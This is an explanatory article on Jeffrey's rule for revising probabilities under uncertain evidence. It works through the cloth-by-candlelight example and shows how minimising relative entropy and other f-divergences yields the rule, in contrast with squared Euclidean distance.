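# Jeffrey's rule, relative entropy and variational inference: what the minimum-divergence derivation shows about belief revision

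## What are Jeffrey's rule and relative entropy?

Jeffrey's rule is a method for revising probabilities when experience makes some propositions more or less likely without making any of them certain. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed it in 1957 as an extension of ordinary conditioning, which revises probabilities after one learns a fact. Relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. A theorem shows that Jeffrey's rule picks the distribution with the smallest relative entropy to the old one among all those that fit the new probabilities. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about how much this theorem shows about the right way to revise beliefs.

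### Degrees of belief and ordinary conditioning

The probabilities here are degrees of belief. A person can believe something outright or believe it to some degree. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, Sophia believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria, and her degree of belief in that is at least twice her degree of belief that Vienna will be sunny tomorrow. One common way to measure a degree of belief is through betting. If you think 0.7 is the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, your degree of belief in rain is 0.7. Frank Ramsey, who did much to found the study of degrees of belief, called it the logic of partial belief in *Truth and Probability*.

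Formally, a person has a set of possibilities and a distribution P that gives each possibility w a number P(w), with the numbers summing to 1. A proposition is a set of possibilities, and its probability is the sum over its members. The conditional probability of A given E is

P(A|E) = P(A and E) / P(E),

provided P(E) is above zero. This too has a betting reading, due to the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti: P(A|E) is the price you now think fair for a bet on A that comes into force only if E occurs.

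If you learn E for certain, and nothing else, ordinary conditioning, which many authors call Bayes' rule, sets your new probability for A equal to your old probability for A given E. In symbols, Q(A) = P(A|E), where Q is the new distribution. For example, if you learn that a fair die has landed on an even number, your probability for a six goes from 1/6 to 1/3.

This step needs a reason, because P(A|E) belongs to your state of mind before you learned anything, and the axioms of probability constrain that state and the later one separately. In a passage quoted in *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982), Ramsey pointed out that coming to know a proposition might, for psychological reasons, alter a person's whole system of beliefs. Conditioning therefore requires both that you become certain of E, Q(E) = 1, and that E bears on every other proposition exactly as it did before,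 Q(A|E) = P(A|E) for every A. The rule follows, since Q(E) = 1 implies Q(A) = Q(A|E), which equals P(A|E) by the second condition. Certainty alone is not enough. A shopkeeper who looks at a piece of cloth in daylight may become certain that it is green and also notice that the weave is finer than expected. The probability of selling it, given that it is green, is then higher than the shopkeeper's old conditional probability.

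### Jeffrey's complaint

Jeffrey objected to the first condition because he held that an observation rarely or never directly raises a proposition's probability to 1.

Diaconis and Zabell illustrate the point with a radio programme. You are about to hear a recording of either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud reading Shakespeare, but you don't know which. When the voice begins, you come to think the reader is fairly likely to be Olivier. Your probabilities have changed, but it is hard to name the proposition you conditioned on. It can't be "the reader is Olivier", because you are still unsure of that. It might be a long description of pitch and vowels, but few listeners could produce one, and to condition on it, they would also need to have given it a probability before the programme started. Diaconis and Zabell write that demanding such a description would be "a logician's parody of a complex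 psychological process".

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey retells the story with Gielgud as the likely reader and accepts that definite features of the voice changed the listener's probabilities. Even if some sentence describes those features, the listener cannot reach the new probabilities by conditioning on it, because the listener cannot state it as something now fully believed and would not recognise it if someone else wrote it out. "The senses are not telegraph lines", Jeffrey wrote, along which the world sends us sentences to condition on. He saw nothing irrational in responding to features one cannot describe, since people recognise their friends' faces and handwriting in the same way.

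The reply has some mathematical support. Diaconis and Zabell prove that when there are finitely many possibilities, any new distribution can arise by conditioning on some extra proposition E in a larger space of possibilities, so long as it gives no probability to anything the old one excluded. But this is little help to the listener, who would have to say what their probability for "A and E" was before the broadcast, for every A that interests them. That is as much work as settling their new opinions from scratch.

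A second difficulty is that evidence may arrive that nobody thought of beforehand. Diaconis and Zabell (1983), in *Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule*, call this the problem of unanticipated knowledge and distinguish it from the problem of probable knowledge in the radio example. Jeffrey's rule is meant to help with both.

### The rule, and the condition behind it

The rule starts from a partition, a set of propositions E1, ..., En of which exactly one is true. The propositions are its cells. Experience gives the cells new probabilities a1, ..., an, which sum to 1; these are the new marginals. The old distribution P is the prior. Jeffrey's rule then fixes the new probability of every proposition A:

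Q(A) = a1 P(A|E1) + a2 P(A|E2) + ... + an P(A|En).

The new probability of A is an average of the old conditional probabilities P(A|Ei), weighted by the new probabilities of the cells Ei. A cell can have a positive new probability only if its prior probability was positive, because otherwise P(A|Ei) is undefined.

It helps to see what happens to a single possibility w inside a cell Ei. The formula reduces to

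Q(w) = P(w) × ai / P(Ei).

Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probability of every possibility in a cell by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay the same. In *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018), the computer scientist Bart Jacobs works through an example from Joseph Halpern. An object is red, blue or green with probability 1/5 each, or yellow with probability 2/5. After a glimpse, the observer assigns probability 0.7 to "green or blue" and 0.3 to "red or yellow". Under Jeffrey's rule, green and blue get 0.35 each, red gets 0.1 and yellow gets 0.2, so yellow is still twice as likely as red.

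This constancy inside the cells is called rigidity. It requires that Q(A|Ei) = P(A|Ei) for every proposition A and every cell Ei with a positive new probability. Once the cells' new probabilities are fixed, rigidity is equivalent to Jeffrey's rule.

Jeffrey's rule follows from rigidity and the law of total probability. By that law, which holds for any distribution, Q(A) is the sum over the cells of Q(Ei) times Q(A|Ei). Since Q(Ei) is ai and rigidity makes Q(A|Ei) equal to P(A|Ei), Q(A) is the sum over the cells of ai times P(A|Ei), which is the rule.

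Conversely, if the rule holds for every proposition, it holds for "A and Ej". This proposition is impossible given any cell other than Ej, so the terms for the other cells are zero and Q(A and Ej) = aj P(A|Ej). Dividing by Q(Ej) = aj gives Q(A|Ej) = P(A|Ej), which is rigidity.

Because of this equivalence, we can derive the rule without relative entropy. Anyone who accepts the new marginals and rigidity must, by the probability axioms, also accept the rule.

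Rigidity is a substantive judgment, however, and it can be false. Jeffrey illustrates it in the radio case with the hypothesis that the reader, whoever he was, loved Vivien Leigh. Before the broadcast, you thought this very likely if the reader was Olivier and unlikely if he was Gielgud. The voice gives you no reason to change either of those conditional opinions. When the probability of Gielgud rises to 0.9, the probability that the reader loved Leigh therefore falls only because Gielgud has more weight in the average. But as Diaconis and Zabell note, the quality of the recording could also give you evidence about its date or manufacture. The probability of a proposition about the date would then change even on the assumption that the reader was Olivier, and the rule with the partition {Olivier, Gielgud} would give the wrong answer.

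Sometimes rigidity follows from a feature of the problem that is easy to check. Diaconis and Zabell imagine three forthcoming trials of a new operation, with eight possible sequences of success and failure. A colleague reports that another hospital has performed the operation 100 times and succeeded 80 times. No set of the eight sequences corresponds to that report, so you can't condition on it. But if your prior gave the same probability to every sequence with the same number of successes, your new distribution should too, because the report gives no information about the order of the next three trials. Given the number of successes, the possible sequences are then equally likely both before and after the report, which is rigidity for the partition into zero, one, two and three successes. You only have to choose new probabilities for the four cells. If you choose 0.39 for exactly two successes,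 each of the three sequences with two successes gets 0.13.

How much Jeffrey's rule constrains a change of belief depends on the partition. If every cell contains a single possibility, rigidity holds trivially, because the conditional probability of any proposition given a cell is 0 or 1 both before and after the change. On a finite set of possibilities, almost any change of belief therefore fits Jeffrey's rule for the finest partition. Jeffrey pointed this out himself, and added that to use that partition "is simply to start over from scratch". The rule saves work, and has consequences that could be wrong, only when at least one cell contains several possibilities.

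Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one cell of the partition gets probability 1. If the partition is {E, not-E} and the new marginals are 1 and 0, the second term of the sum drops out, leaving Q(A) = P(A|E). The same holds for E in a partition with more cells.

### The cloth by candlelight

Jeffrey's standard example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. Suppose that before looking, you give probability 0.30 to the cloth being green, 0.30 to blue and 0.40 to violet. In the poor light it looks green, but you can't rule out blue or violet, and your probabilities become 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. You also care whether the cloth will sell tomorrow. The chance of a sale is 0.4 if it is green or blue and 0.8 if it is violet, and seeing the cloth by candlelight doesn't change these chances.

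The prior probability of a sale is 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.56. Jeffrey's rule gives a new probability of 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42. The probabilities of all six possibilities change as follows.

| Possibility | Prior | Factor | After the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, sold | 0.12 | 7/3 | 0.28 |
| Green, unsold | 0.18 | 7/3 | 0.42 |
| Blue, sold | 0.12 | 5/6 | 0.10 |
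| Blue, unsold | 0.18 | 5/6 | 0.15 |
| Violet, sold | 0.32 | 1/8 | 0.04 |
| Violet, unsold | 0.08 | 1/8 | 0.01 |

The three factors are the ratios of new to old probability for the three colours. Because they all differ, no coarser partition would reproduce the whole table. A partition into "violet" and "not violet" would be enough to find the probability of a sale, since green and blue cloth sell equally well. But it would keep green and blue equally probable, whereas the look in candlelight made green more probable than blue.

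### Where the rule came from

Jeffrey set out the rule in his 1957 Princeton doctoral thesis and later in a chapter called "Probability Kinematics" in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. The rule is still called "probability kinematics", and also "Jeffrey conditioning".

Diaconis and Zabell credit the Oxford astronomer W. F. Donkin with partly anticipating Jeffrey's rule in 1851, and they reprint a horse-racing problem from the 1901 edition of W. A. Whitworth's textbook *Choice and Chance*. Three horses are entered, with known chances of winning, when news in favour of the first reduces its chance of losing in the ratio 18 to 11. Whitworth answers that the other two horses' chances of winning must each shrink in the same ratio. This is Jeffrey's rule for the partition "the first horse wins" and "the first horse loses", in the form that multiplies every probability in a cell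 by one factor. Whitworth treats the problem as arithmetic and does not defend the assumption that the news leaves the relative chances of the other two horses unchanged. Jeffrey made that assumption explicit and argued that evidence is usually uncertain.

### Relative entropy

For two distributions Q and P over the same possibilities, the relative entropy of Q with respect to P is

KL(Q‖P) = the sum over all w of Q(w) log(Q(w)/P(w)),

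with natural logarithms. A possibility with Q(w) = 0 contributes nothing. The logarithm is positive where Q gives more probability than P and negative where it gives less, and the sum is the average of these logarithms, weighted by Q.

The weighting makes the order matter. Take Jeffrey's figures for the radio programme, so that P gives 0.5 to each reader, and Q gives 0.9 to Gielgud and 0.1 to Olivier. Then

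KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368,

KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.

The probability of Olivier has the biggest proportional change, falling to a fifth of what it was. This change has a weight of only 0.1 in the first sum and 0.5 in the second. Relative entropy is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, since an ordinary distance is the same in both directions.

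Someone choosing a new distribution Q to replace a prior P can minimise either KL(Q‖P), the candidate-first order, or KL(P‖Q), the candidate-second order, and the two can lead to different choices. The usual theorem about Jeffrey's rule uses the candidate-first order, but other results place the candidate elsewhere. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, use relative entropy to compare observations, in the first argument, with the predictions that follow from a person's beliefs, in the second. Their theorem is different from the usual one, despite the similar title, because the beliefs being revised determine the second argument.

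Individual terms of the sum can be negative, as in both calculations above, but the total never is. The proof needs only the fact that log x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the possibilities to which Q gives positive probability,

−KL(Q‖P) = sum of Q(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)) ≤ sum of Q(w) (P(w)/Q(w) − 1) = sum of P(w) − sum of Q(w).

The last sum is 1 and the one before it is at most 1, so the right-hand side is at most zero and KL(Q‖P) is at least zero. It equals zero only if P(w) = Q(w) for every w. A person who minimises relative entropy to the prior under no constraint will therefore leave the prior unchanged.

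Relative entropy is infinite when Q gives positive probability to a possibility that P gives probability zero, because the ratio Q(w)/P(w) then divides by zero. With finitely many possibilities, this is the only way it can be infinite. With infinitely many, the sum can also grow without limit when P's probabilities shrink much faster than Q's. In the candidate-first order, a prior probability of zero is permanent because any candidate that makes it positive has infinite relative entropy.

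When the candidate comes second, the divergence is infinite if the candidate gives zero probability to something the prior considered possible. This happens in ordinary conditioning. Suppose you learn for certain that the cloth is green, which had a prior probability of 0.30. Conditioning multiplies the probability of every remaining possibility by 1/0.30, so KL(Q‖P) is log(1/0.30), or about 1.20. But the prior gave blue and violet a combined probability of 0.70 and the new distribution gives them zero, so KL(P‖Q) is infinite. It is also infinite for every other candidate that makes green certain, so minimizing it cannot single out conditioning, or anything else, as the smallest change.

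## How does minimising relative entropy give Jeffrey's rule?

The task is to find the distribution Q that minimises KL(Q‖P) subject to Q(Ei) = ai for every cell of the partition. In the cloth example, every candidate must give 0.70 to green, 0.25 to blue and 0.05 to violet, but it may change the chance of a sale given each colour. Before the observation, these chances were 0.4 for green, 0.4 for blue and 0.8 for violet. Relative entropy is smallest when all three stay the same, as Jeffrey's rule requires.

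The proofs below assume, as the rule itself does, that every cell with a positive new probability also had a positive prior probability.

### Splitting the relative entropy by cell

Take a possibility w in cell Ei and any candidate Q with the new marginals. The probability of w is the probability of its cell times its probability within the cell, so Q(w) = ai Q(w|Ei) and P(w) = P(Ei) P(w|Ei). Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms,

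log(Q(w)/P(w)) = log(ai/P(Ei)) + log(Q(w|Ei)/P(w|Ei)).

KL(Q‖P) is the average of the left-hand side, weighted by Q. Averaging the right-hand side inside each cell and then across the cells gives

KL(Q‖P) = sum of ai log(ai/P(Ei)) + sum of ai KL(Q(·|Ei)‖P(·|Ei)),

where Q(·|Ei) is the distribution Q conditional on the cell Ei. The sum of ai log(ai/P(Ei)) is the relative entropy between the new and old marginals; call it the between-cell part. The constraint fixes every ai and the prior fixes every P(Ei), so the between-cell part is the same for all candidates.

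The remaining within-cell part is a weighted sum of relative entropies. None of these can be negative, so the sum has a minimum of zero, which it reaches only if Q(·|Ei) = P(·|Ei) for every cell with a positive new probability. This condition is rigidity, and together with the new marginals it is equivalent to Jeffrey's rule, so the minimum is unique.

In *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen describes the same reasoning in two steps. He first minimises relative entropy over the coarsest partition relevant to the constraint, then keeps the old conditional probabilities within each cell. With Jeffrey's constraint, the first step leaves no choice, because the new marginals already give every cell its probability. It also follows that the answer does not depend on how finely you describe the possibilities. If the shopkeeper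 distinguishes a morning sale from an afternoon sale, there are nine possibilities instead of six, but the new probability of a sale is still 0.42 and the minimum relative entropy is the same.

### The cloth example in numbers

For the cloth, the between-cell part is

0.70 log(0.70/0.30) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.30) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.40) = 0.593 − 0.046 − 0.104 = 0.444,

to three decimal places. No candidate can go below this, and the distribution given by Jeffrey's rule reaches it. The following table compares it with three rivals that have the same colour probabilities.

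| Chance of a sale if green, blue, violet | Probability of a sale | Within-cell part | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 (Jeffrey's rule) | 0.42 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.014 | 0.458 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.011 | 0.455 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.057 | 0.500 |

Raising the chance of a sale for green cloth from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.7 × (0.5 log(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.6)), or about 0.014, to the relative entropy. Cutting the chance for violet cloth from 0.8 to 0.5 is a much larger change, but it adds less because violet now has a weight of only 0.05.

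The last rival keeps the overall probability of a sale at its old value of 0.56. Its relative entropy is higher than that of the update that keeps the conditional probabilities fixed and lets the probability of a sale fall to 0.42. This may seem surprising for a principle of least change, since the shopkeeper was looking at the colour and not at the market. But green is now much more probable, so keeping the probability of a sale at 0.56 would require the shopkeeper to raise the probability that green cloth sells.

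The extra amount for each rival has a geometrical meaning. The mathematician Imre Csiszár showed in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (1975) that relative entropy behaves in some respects like squared distance. If J is the distribution given by Jeffrey's rule and Q is any candidate with the same marginals, then

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖J) + KL(J‖P).

This has the form of Pythagoras' theorem, with the right angle at J. For the rival that gives green cloth an even chance of selling, the equation is 0.458 = 0.014 + 0.444. Csiszár calls the distribution in a convex set that is closest to the prior the prior's projection onto that set, by analogy with dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. Jeffrey's rule is therefore an information projection.

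### The same result from Lagrange multipliers

Another proof uses Lagrange multipliers, the standard method in calculus for minimising a quantity under constraints. Assign a number λi to each cell and form

L = sum over w of Q(w) log(Q(w)/P(w)) − sum over i of λi (Q(Ei) − ai).

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each Q(w) is zero. For a possibility w in cell Ei, this means

log(Q(w)/P(w)) + 1 − λi = 0, so Q(w) = P(w) exp(λi − 1).

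Possibilities in the same cell share the same λi, so their probabilities all change by the same factor. The constraint determines the factor: adding up Q(w) over the cell gives ai = P(Ei) exp(λi − 1), and so exp(λi − 1) = ai/P(Ei). Hence

Q(w) = P(w) × ai/P(Ei),

which is Jeffrey's rule for a single possibility. For the cloth, the factors are 7/3, 5/6 and 1/8, as before.

The point where the derivative is zero is the unique minimum of L, because x log x is strictly convex and so L curves upwards in every direction. No finite λi makes the exponential zero, so if a cell's new probability is zero, you give its possibilities probability zero at the start and apply the method to the others.

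The multipliers also measure how sensitive the minimum is to the new marginals. Because the marginals sum to 1, you can only raise one by lowering another, and the minimum changes at a rate equal to the difference between their multipliers. For green and violet, the difference is log(7/3) − log(1/8), or about 2.93. If the shopkeeper moved another 0.01 of probability from violet to green, the minimum would rise by about 0.03.

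Adom Giffin derives the rule for continuous quantities in *Maximum Entropy* (2009). In the derivation, an experimenter has a joint distribution over data x and an unknown parameter θ, but is uncertain what the data were and so has a new distribution over x instead of a single value. Minimising relative entropy replaces the old distribution of x with the new one and leaves the probability of θ given each x unchanged.

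### Williams's principle of minimum information

P. M. Williams generalised this minimisation in *Bayesian Conditionalization and the Principle of Minimum Information* (1980). His principle is that whatever constraints new evidence places on your probabilities, whether new marginals or something else, you should adopt the distribution that satisfies them with the least information relative to your prior, where "information" means relative entropy.

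Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which the constraint is Q(E) = 1. The within-cell part is zero when the probabilities conditional on E stay the same, and the between-cell part is 1 × log(1/P(E)). The minimum relative entropy is therefore −log P(E), which is larger the less you expected E. Becoming certain that the cloth is green gives the earlier figure of 1.20, compared with 0.444 for the look by candlelight. Learning something you already believed to degree 0.99 gives only 0.01.

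Kostecki (2014), in *Lüders' and quantum Jeffrey's rules as entropic projections*, describes Jeffrey's rule as the result of weakening the constraint behind conditioning to allow some uncertainty. He also notes, as Williams acknowledged, that Williams's derivation does not cover the usual statistical problem, where hypotheses and observations belong to separate spaces connected by conditional probabilities. Giffin addresses this by putting both into one joint distribution and minimising relative entropy over it.

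The principle also applies when evidence changes the probabilities of propositions that can be true together. Suppose propositions U1, ..., Un have new probabilities α1, ..., αn. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities* (2003), use Csiszár's theorems to give the solution. Each proposition has its own factor, and you multiply the prior probability of each possibility by the factors of all the propositions true in it, then divide by a constant so that the total is 1. In a partition, exactly one proposition is true in each possibility, so only one factor applies and the solution reduces to Jeffrey's rule.

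When the events overlap, the factors are no longer simple ratios of new to old probability. Suppose the shopkeeper starts with probabilities of 0.30 for green and 0.56 for a sale, then gives 0.70 to green after the look and 0.60 to a sale because of a customer's remark. The factors that satisfy both constraints are about 6.16 for green and 1.74 for a sale, with a dividing constant of 3.42.

| Possibility | Prior | After both constraints |
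|---|---|---|
| Green, sold | 0.12 | 0.376 |
| Green, unsold | 0.18 | 0.324 |
| Not green, sold | 0.44 | 0.224 |
| Not green, unsold | 0.26 | 0.076 |

The factor for a sale is much larger than 0.60/0.56 because making green more probable would by itself lower the probability of a sale, and the factor has to offset that. The chance of a sale given green also rises, from 0.4 to 0.54. Rigidity therefore fails for the partition into green and not green, although it still holds for the partition into the four possibilities in the table.

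Van Fraassen gives three reasons for accepting Williams's principle. It agrees with conditioning when the evidence makes a proposition certain, and it agrees with Jeffrey's rule in cases like the candlelight example. If relative entropy is a good measure of information, the principle also rules out conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. Van Fraassen calls this assumption about relative entropy the weak link, because the arguments for the measure start from general requirements that not everyone finds modest. The first two reasons use the familiar rules to support the principle, so someone who wants the principle to support Jeffrey's rule can't also use those reasons without arguing in a circle.

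### When is there exactly one minimum?

Williams's principle of minimising relative entropy is useful only if a minimum exists, and it can fail in four ways to determine a single distribution.

1. No distribution satisfies the constraints. You can't give 0.7 to green and 0.4 to blue, because the total would exceed 1.
2. Some distributions satisfy the constraints, but all of them have infinite relative entropy. This happens if the shopkeeper comes to think the cloth may be red after giving red a prior probability of zero.
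3. Candidates come closer and closer to a lowest value, but none reaches it. If the constraint is that green has a probability greater than 0.7, then 0.71 is better than 0.72, 0.701 is better still, and there is no best.
4. Several candidates tie. Suppose you learn only that your probability for Gielgud should be either 0.1 or 0.9, when it was 0.5. Both options have a relative entropy of 0.368.

Csiszár proved that none of these failures can occur if the set of candidates is convex, is closed, and contains at least one distribution with finite relative entropy. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. It is closed if a sequence of its members can't converge to something outside it. The Gielgud constraint is not convex, since it excludes the midpoint of its two options, and the constraint "greater than 0.7" is not closed.

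His proof rests on an identity. Let Q1 and Q2 be two candidates and let M be their midpoint, which gives every possibility the average of their probabilities. Then

KL(Q1‖P) + KL(Q2‖P) = 2 KL(M‖P) + KL(Q1‖M) + KL(Q2‖M).

Suppose two different distributions, Q1 and Q2, tie for the minimum, and let M be their average. Since neither equals M, both KL(Q1‖M) and KL(Q2‖M) are positive, so KL(M‖P) must be lower than the supposed minimum. But M is also a candidate, because the set of candidates is convex, so Q1 and Q2 cannot tie for the minimum.

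The same identity shows that a minimum exists. Some sequence of candidates has relative entropies that approach the greatest lower bound, the highest number that no candidate's relative entropy falls below. The midpoint M of any two candidates Q1 and Q2 in the sequence is also a candidate, so its relative entropy can't fall below the bound. The identity then forces KL(Q1‖M) and KL(Q2‖M) towards zero for pairs far along the sequence, so the sequence converges to one distribution. Because the set is closed, this limit is a candidate, and Csiszár shows that its relative entropy is no higher than the bound. The argument needs a candidate with finite relative entropy because otherwise the bound would be infinite and nothing would follow from the identity.

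Jeffrey's constraint meets these conditions. Any mixture of distributions that give probability ai to each cell Ei also gives ai to Ei, and so does the limit of any sequence of such distributions. For the distribution given by Jeffrey's rule, the relative entropy consists only of the between-cell part, which is finite because there are finitely many cells, all with positive prior probability.

### Who derived it first

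The sources disagree about who first derived Jeffrey's rule by minimising relative entropy. Kostecki credits Williams, while Wagner's *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) cites a 1976 article by S. J. May. The dates count against Kostecki's attribution, since Williams first gave his paper as a talk in 1978 and published it in 1980. May had written a doctoral thesis on minimum-change principles and Jeffrey's rule in 1973, and also published a paper on the subject with William Harper in 1976. Van Fraassen's *Rational Belief and Probability Kinematics* (1980) cites both May and Harper's paper and Williams's talk.

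Diaconis and Zabell also connect the result with Griffeath and Snell's *Optimal Stopping in the Stock Market* (1974), a probability paper published a year after May's thesis. Statisticians also had a more general theorem, which Csiszár attributes to Solomon Kullback. By that theorem, a candidate J minimises relative entropy if the average of log(J(w)/P(w)) is the same under every candidate. For Jeffrey's rule, this logarithm equals log(ai/P(Ei)) throughout the cell Ei, so its average depends only on the new marginals, which all the candidates share.

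### What the minimisation settles

Wagner objects that the derivation discards the judgment that justifies the rule. On Jeffrey's account, you must judge both what the new marginals are and that the evidence has left the probabilities conditional on each cell unchanged (rigidity). The minimisation is constrained only by the new marginals, so it yields rigidity without requiring anyone to judge whether it holds in the case at hand. Wagner calls this "mechanical updating", a phrase he borrows from Diaconis and Zabell.

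The cloth example shows why the objection matters. Suppose that by candlelight the shopkeeper also notices a finer weave than expected, and now thinks the cloth has an even chance of selling if it is green. The colour probabilities are still 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The shopkeeper's new opinions are the candidate with a relative entropy of 0.458. Minimising relative entropy selects the candidate with 0.444 instead, even though the shopkeeper has a good reason for the new opinions.

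A defender of Williams's principle can reply that the shopkeeper left out a constraint. If you add the requirement that the chance of a sale given green is 0.5, the candidate with 0.458 becomes the minimum. But this brings back the judgment that Wagner said was missing. Before minimising, the shopkeeper has to decide whether the evidence bears on anything besides the colours, and deciding that it doesn't means judging that rigidity holds.

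Wagner also calls it "a fluke" that the minimisation and Jeffrey's rule agree, because they give different results when he extends the rule to evidence that sets only lower bounds on the new probabilities. For a partition, though, "fluke" is too strong. The within-cell part of relative entropy measures only departures from rigidity, so once the marginals are fixed, minimising the total relative entropy must produce rigidity. Many other measures of closeness also lead to Jeffrey's rule.

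The new marginals come from outside the derivation. If the candlelight misled the shopkeeper into giving 0.70 to violet and 0.05 to green, the minimisation would give 0.68 as the new probability of a sale, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

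## Would another measure of closeness give the same rule?

Relative entropy is one of many ways to measure how far a new distribution is from an old one. Diaconis and Zabell showed in *Updating Subjective Probability* that Jeffrey's rule also gives the closest candidate under a large family of other measures. Squared Euclidean distance is not in this family and leads to a different rule. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference counts against Jeffrey's rule or against the Euclidean measure.

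### Measures that agree

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratios Q(w)/P(w):

D(Q, P) = sum over w of P(w) f(Q(w)/P(w)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. A function is convex if a straight line between two points of its graph never passes below the graph. It is strictly convex if the line lies above the graph everywhere between the two points. Each choice of f gives a different measure.

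| Measure | f(t) |
|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P), candidate-first | t log t |
| KL(P‖Q), candidate-second | −log t |
| Squared Hellinger distance | (√t − 1)² |
| Chi-squared divergence | (t − 1)² |
| Variation distance | half the absolute value of t − 1 |

All of these except variation distance have a strictly convex f. By Diaconis and Zabell's theorem, Jeffrey's rule gives the only candidate with the smallest divergence from the prior whenever f is strictly convex.

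The proof works on one cell at a time. Suppose for simplicity that every possibility has a positive prior probability. In cell Ei, the average of the ratios Q(w)/P(w), weighted by P(w|Ei), is ai/P(Ei), whatever the candidate does inside the cell. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so the cell contributes at least

P(Ei) f(ai/P(Ei))

to the divergence. When f is strictly convex, a candidate reaches this minimum only if all the ratios in the cell are equal. Equal ratios mean that every possibility in the cell changes by the same factor, which is Jeffrey's rule.

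The theorem covers the candidate-second order, with one exception. If a new marginal is zero, KL(P‖Q) is infinite for every candidate, as in the earlier case of becoming certain that the cloth is green. Otherwise it splits by cell in the same way as KL(Q‖P):

KL(P‖Q) = sum of P(Ei) log(P(Ei)/ai) + sum of P(Ei) KL(P(·|Ei)‖Q(·|Ei)).

The new marginals fix the first sum. The second is zero only if the conditional probabilities within every cell stay the same. It is weighted by the old cell probabilities, rather than the new ones as in the candidate-first order. The results for the cloth and the three rivals considered earlier are as follows.

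| Chance of a sale if green, blue, violet | KL(Q‖P) | KL(P‖Q) | Variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 (Jeffrey's rule) | 0.444 | 0.632 | 0.40 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.458 | 0.638 | 0.40 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.709 | 0.40 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.657 | 0.40 |

The two orders of relative entropy rank the rivals to Jeffrey's rule differently. Of the three departures, cutting the chance that violet cloth sells from 0.8 to 0.5 gives the smallest divergence in the candidate-first order, which uses violet's new weight of 0.05, but the largest in the candidate-second order, which uses its old weight of 0.40. Jeffrey's rule has the lowest divergence in both orders, because any change to the conditional probabilities inside a cell adds to the divergence.

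Variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between Q(w) and P(w). It equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one proposition. Jeffrey's rule minimises it too, but so do all three rivals. A candidate ties with Jeffrey's rule as long as no possibility loses probability in a cell that gains it, and none gains probability in a cell that loses it. For the cloth, the probability of a sale could then be anywhere between 0.19 and 0.69. Someone who measured closeness by variation distance could follow Jeffrey's rule, but would need another reason to choose it over the alternatives.

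### What the agreement supports

The theorem makes the case for Jeffrey's rule less dependent on relative entropy. A person who thinks Hellinger distance is the right measure of change, or who can't decide between the two orders of relative entropy, will still update by Jeffrey's rule on a partition.

For the same reason, Jeffrey's rule is poor evidence for relative entropy. Van Fraassen accepted Williams's principle partly because it agrees with Jeffrey's rule, but minimizing Hellinger distance or chi-squared divergence gives the same rule. The choice between these principles matters when the evidence goes beyond the probabilities of a single partition, because they then give different results.

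The agreement is also less surprising than it may look, because there is a partial converse to the theorem. Suppose a measure adds up one smooth term F(Q(w), P(w)) for each possibility, and minimising it always gives Jeffrey's rule. At the minimum, shifting a little probability between two possibilities in the same cell can't reduce the total, so the slope of F in its first argument is the same for both. Under Jeffrey's rule, the two possibilities have the same ratio Q(w)/P(w), but their prior probabilities could be almost anything. The slope must therefore depend only on the ratio. Integrating it gives

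F(Q(w), P(w)) = P(w) f(Q(w)/P(w)),

plus a term that doesn't involve Q and so makes no difference to the choice. Among measures of this additive kind, then, only f-divergences always lead to Jeffrey's rule. Anyone who insists on an f-divergence has in effect already decided to keep the proportions inside each cell.

### Squared Euclidean distance

The squared Euclidean distance between Q and P is the sum of (Q(w) − P(w))². Setting the derivative to zero, as in the proof by Lagrange multipliers, gives 2(Q(w) − P(w)) = λi for every possibility w in cell Ei. Minimizing this distance therefore adds the same amount to the probability of every possibility in a cell, whereas Jeffrey's rule multiplies those probabilities by the same factor.

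In the cloth example, green gains 0.40, so its two possibilities gain 0.20 each. Blue loses 0.05, or 0.025 from each possibility. Violet loses 0.35, which would be 0.175 from each, but unsold violet cloth had a probability of only 0.08. Since a probability can't be negative, unsold violet cloth drops to zero, and sold violet cloth is left with all of violet's remaining 0.05.

| Possibility | Prior | Jeffrey's rule | Euclidean rule |
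|---|---|---|---|
| Green, sold | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Green, unsold | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Blue, sold | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Blue, unsold | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.155 |
| Violet, sold | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Violet, unsold | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |

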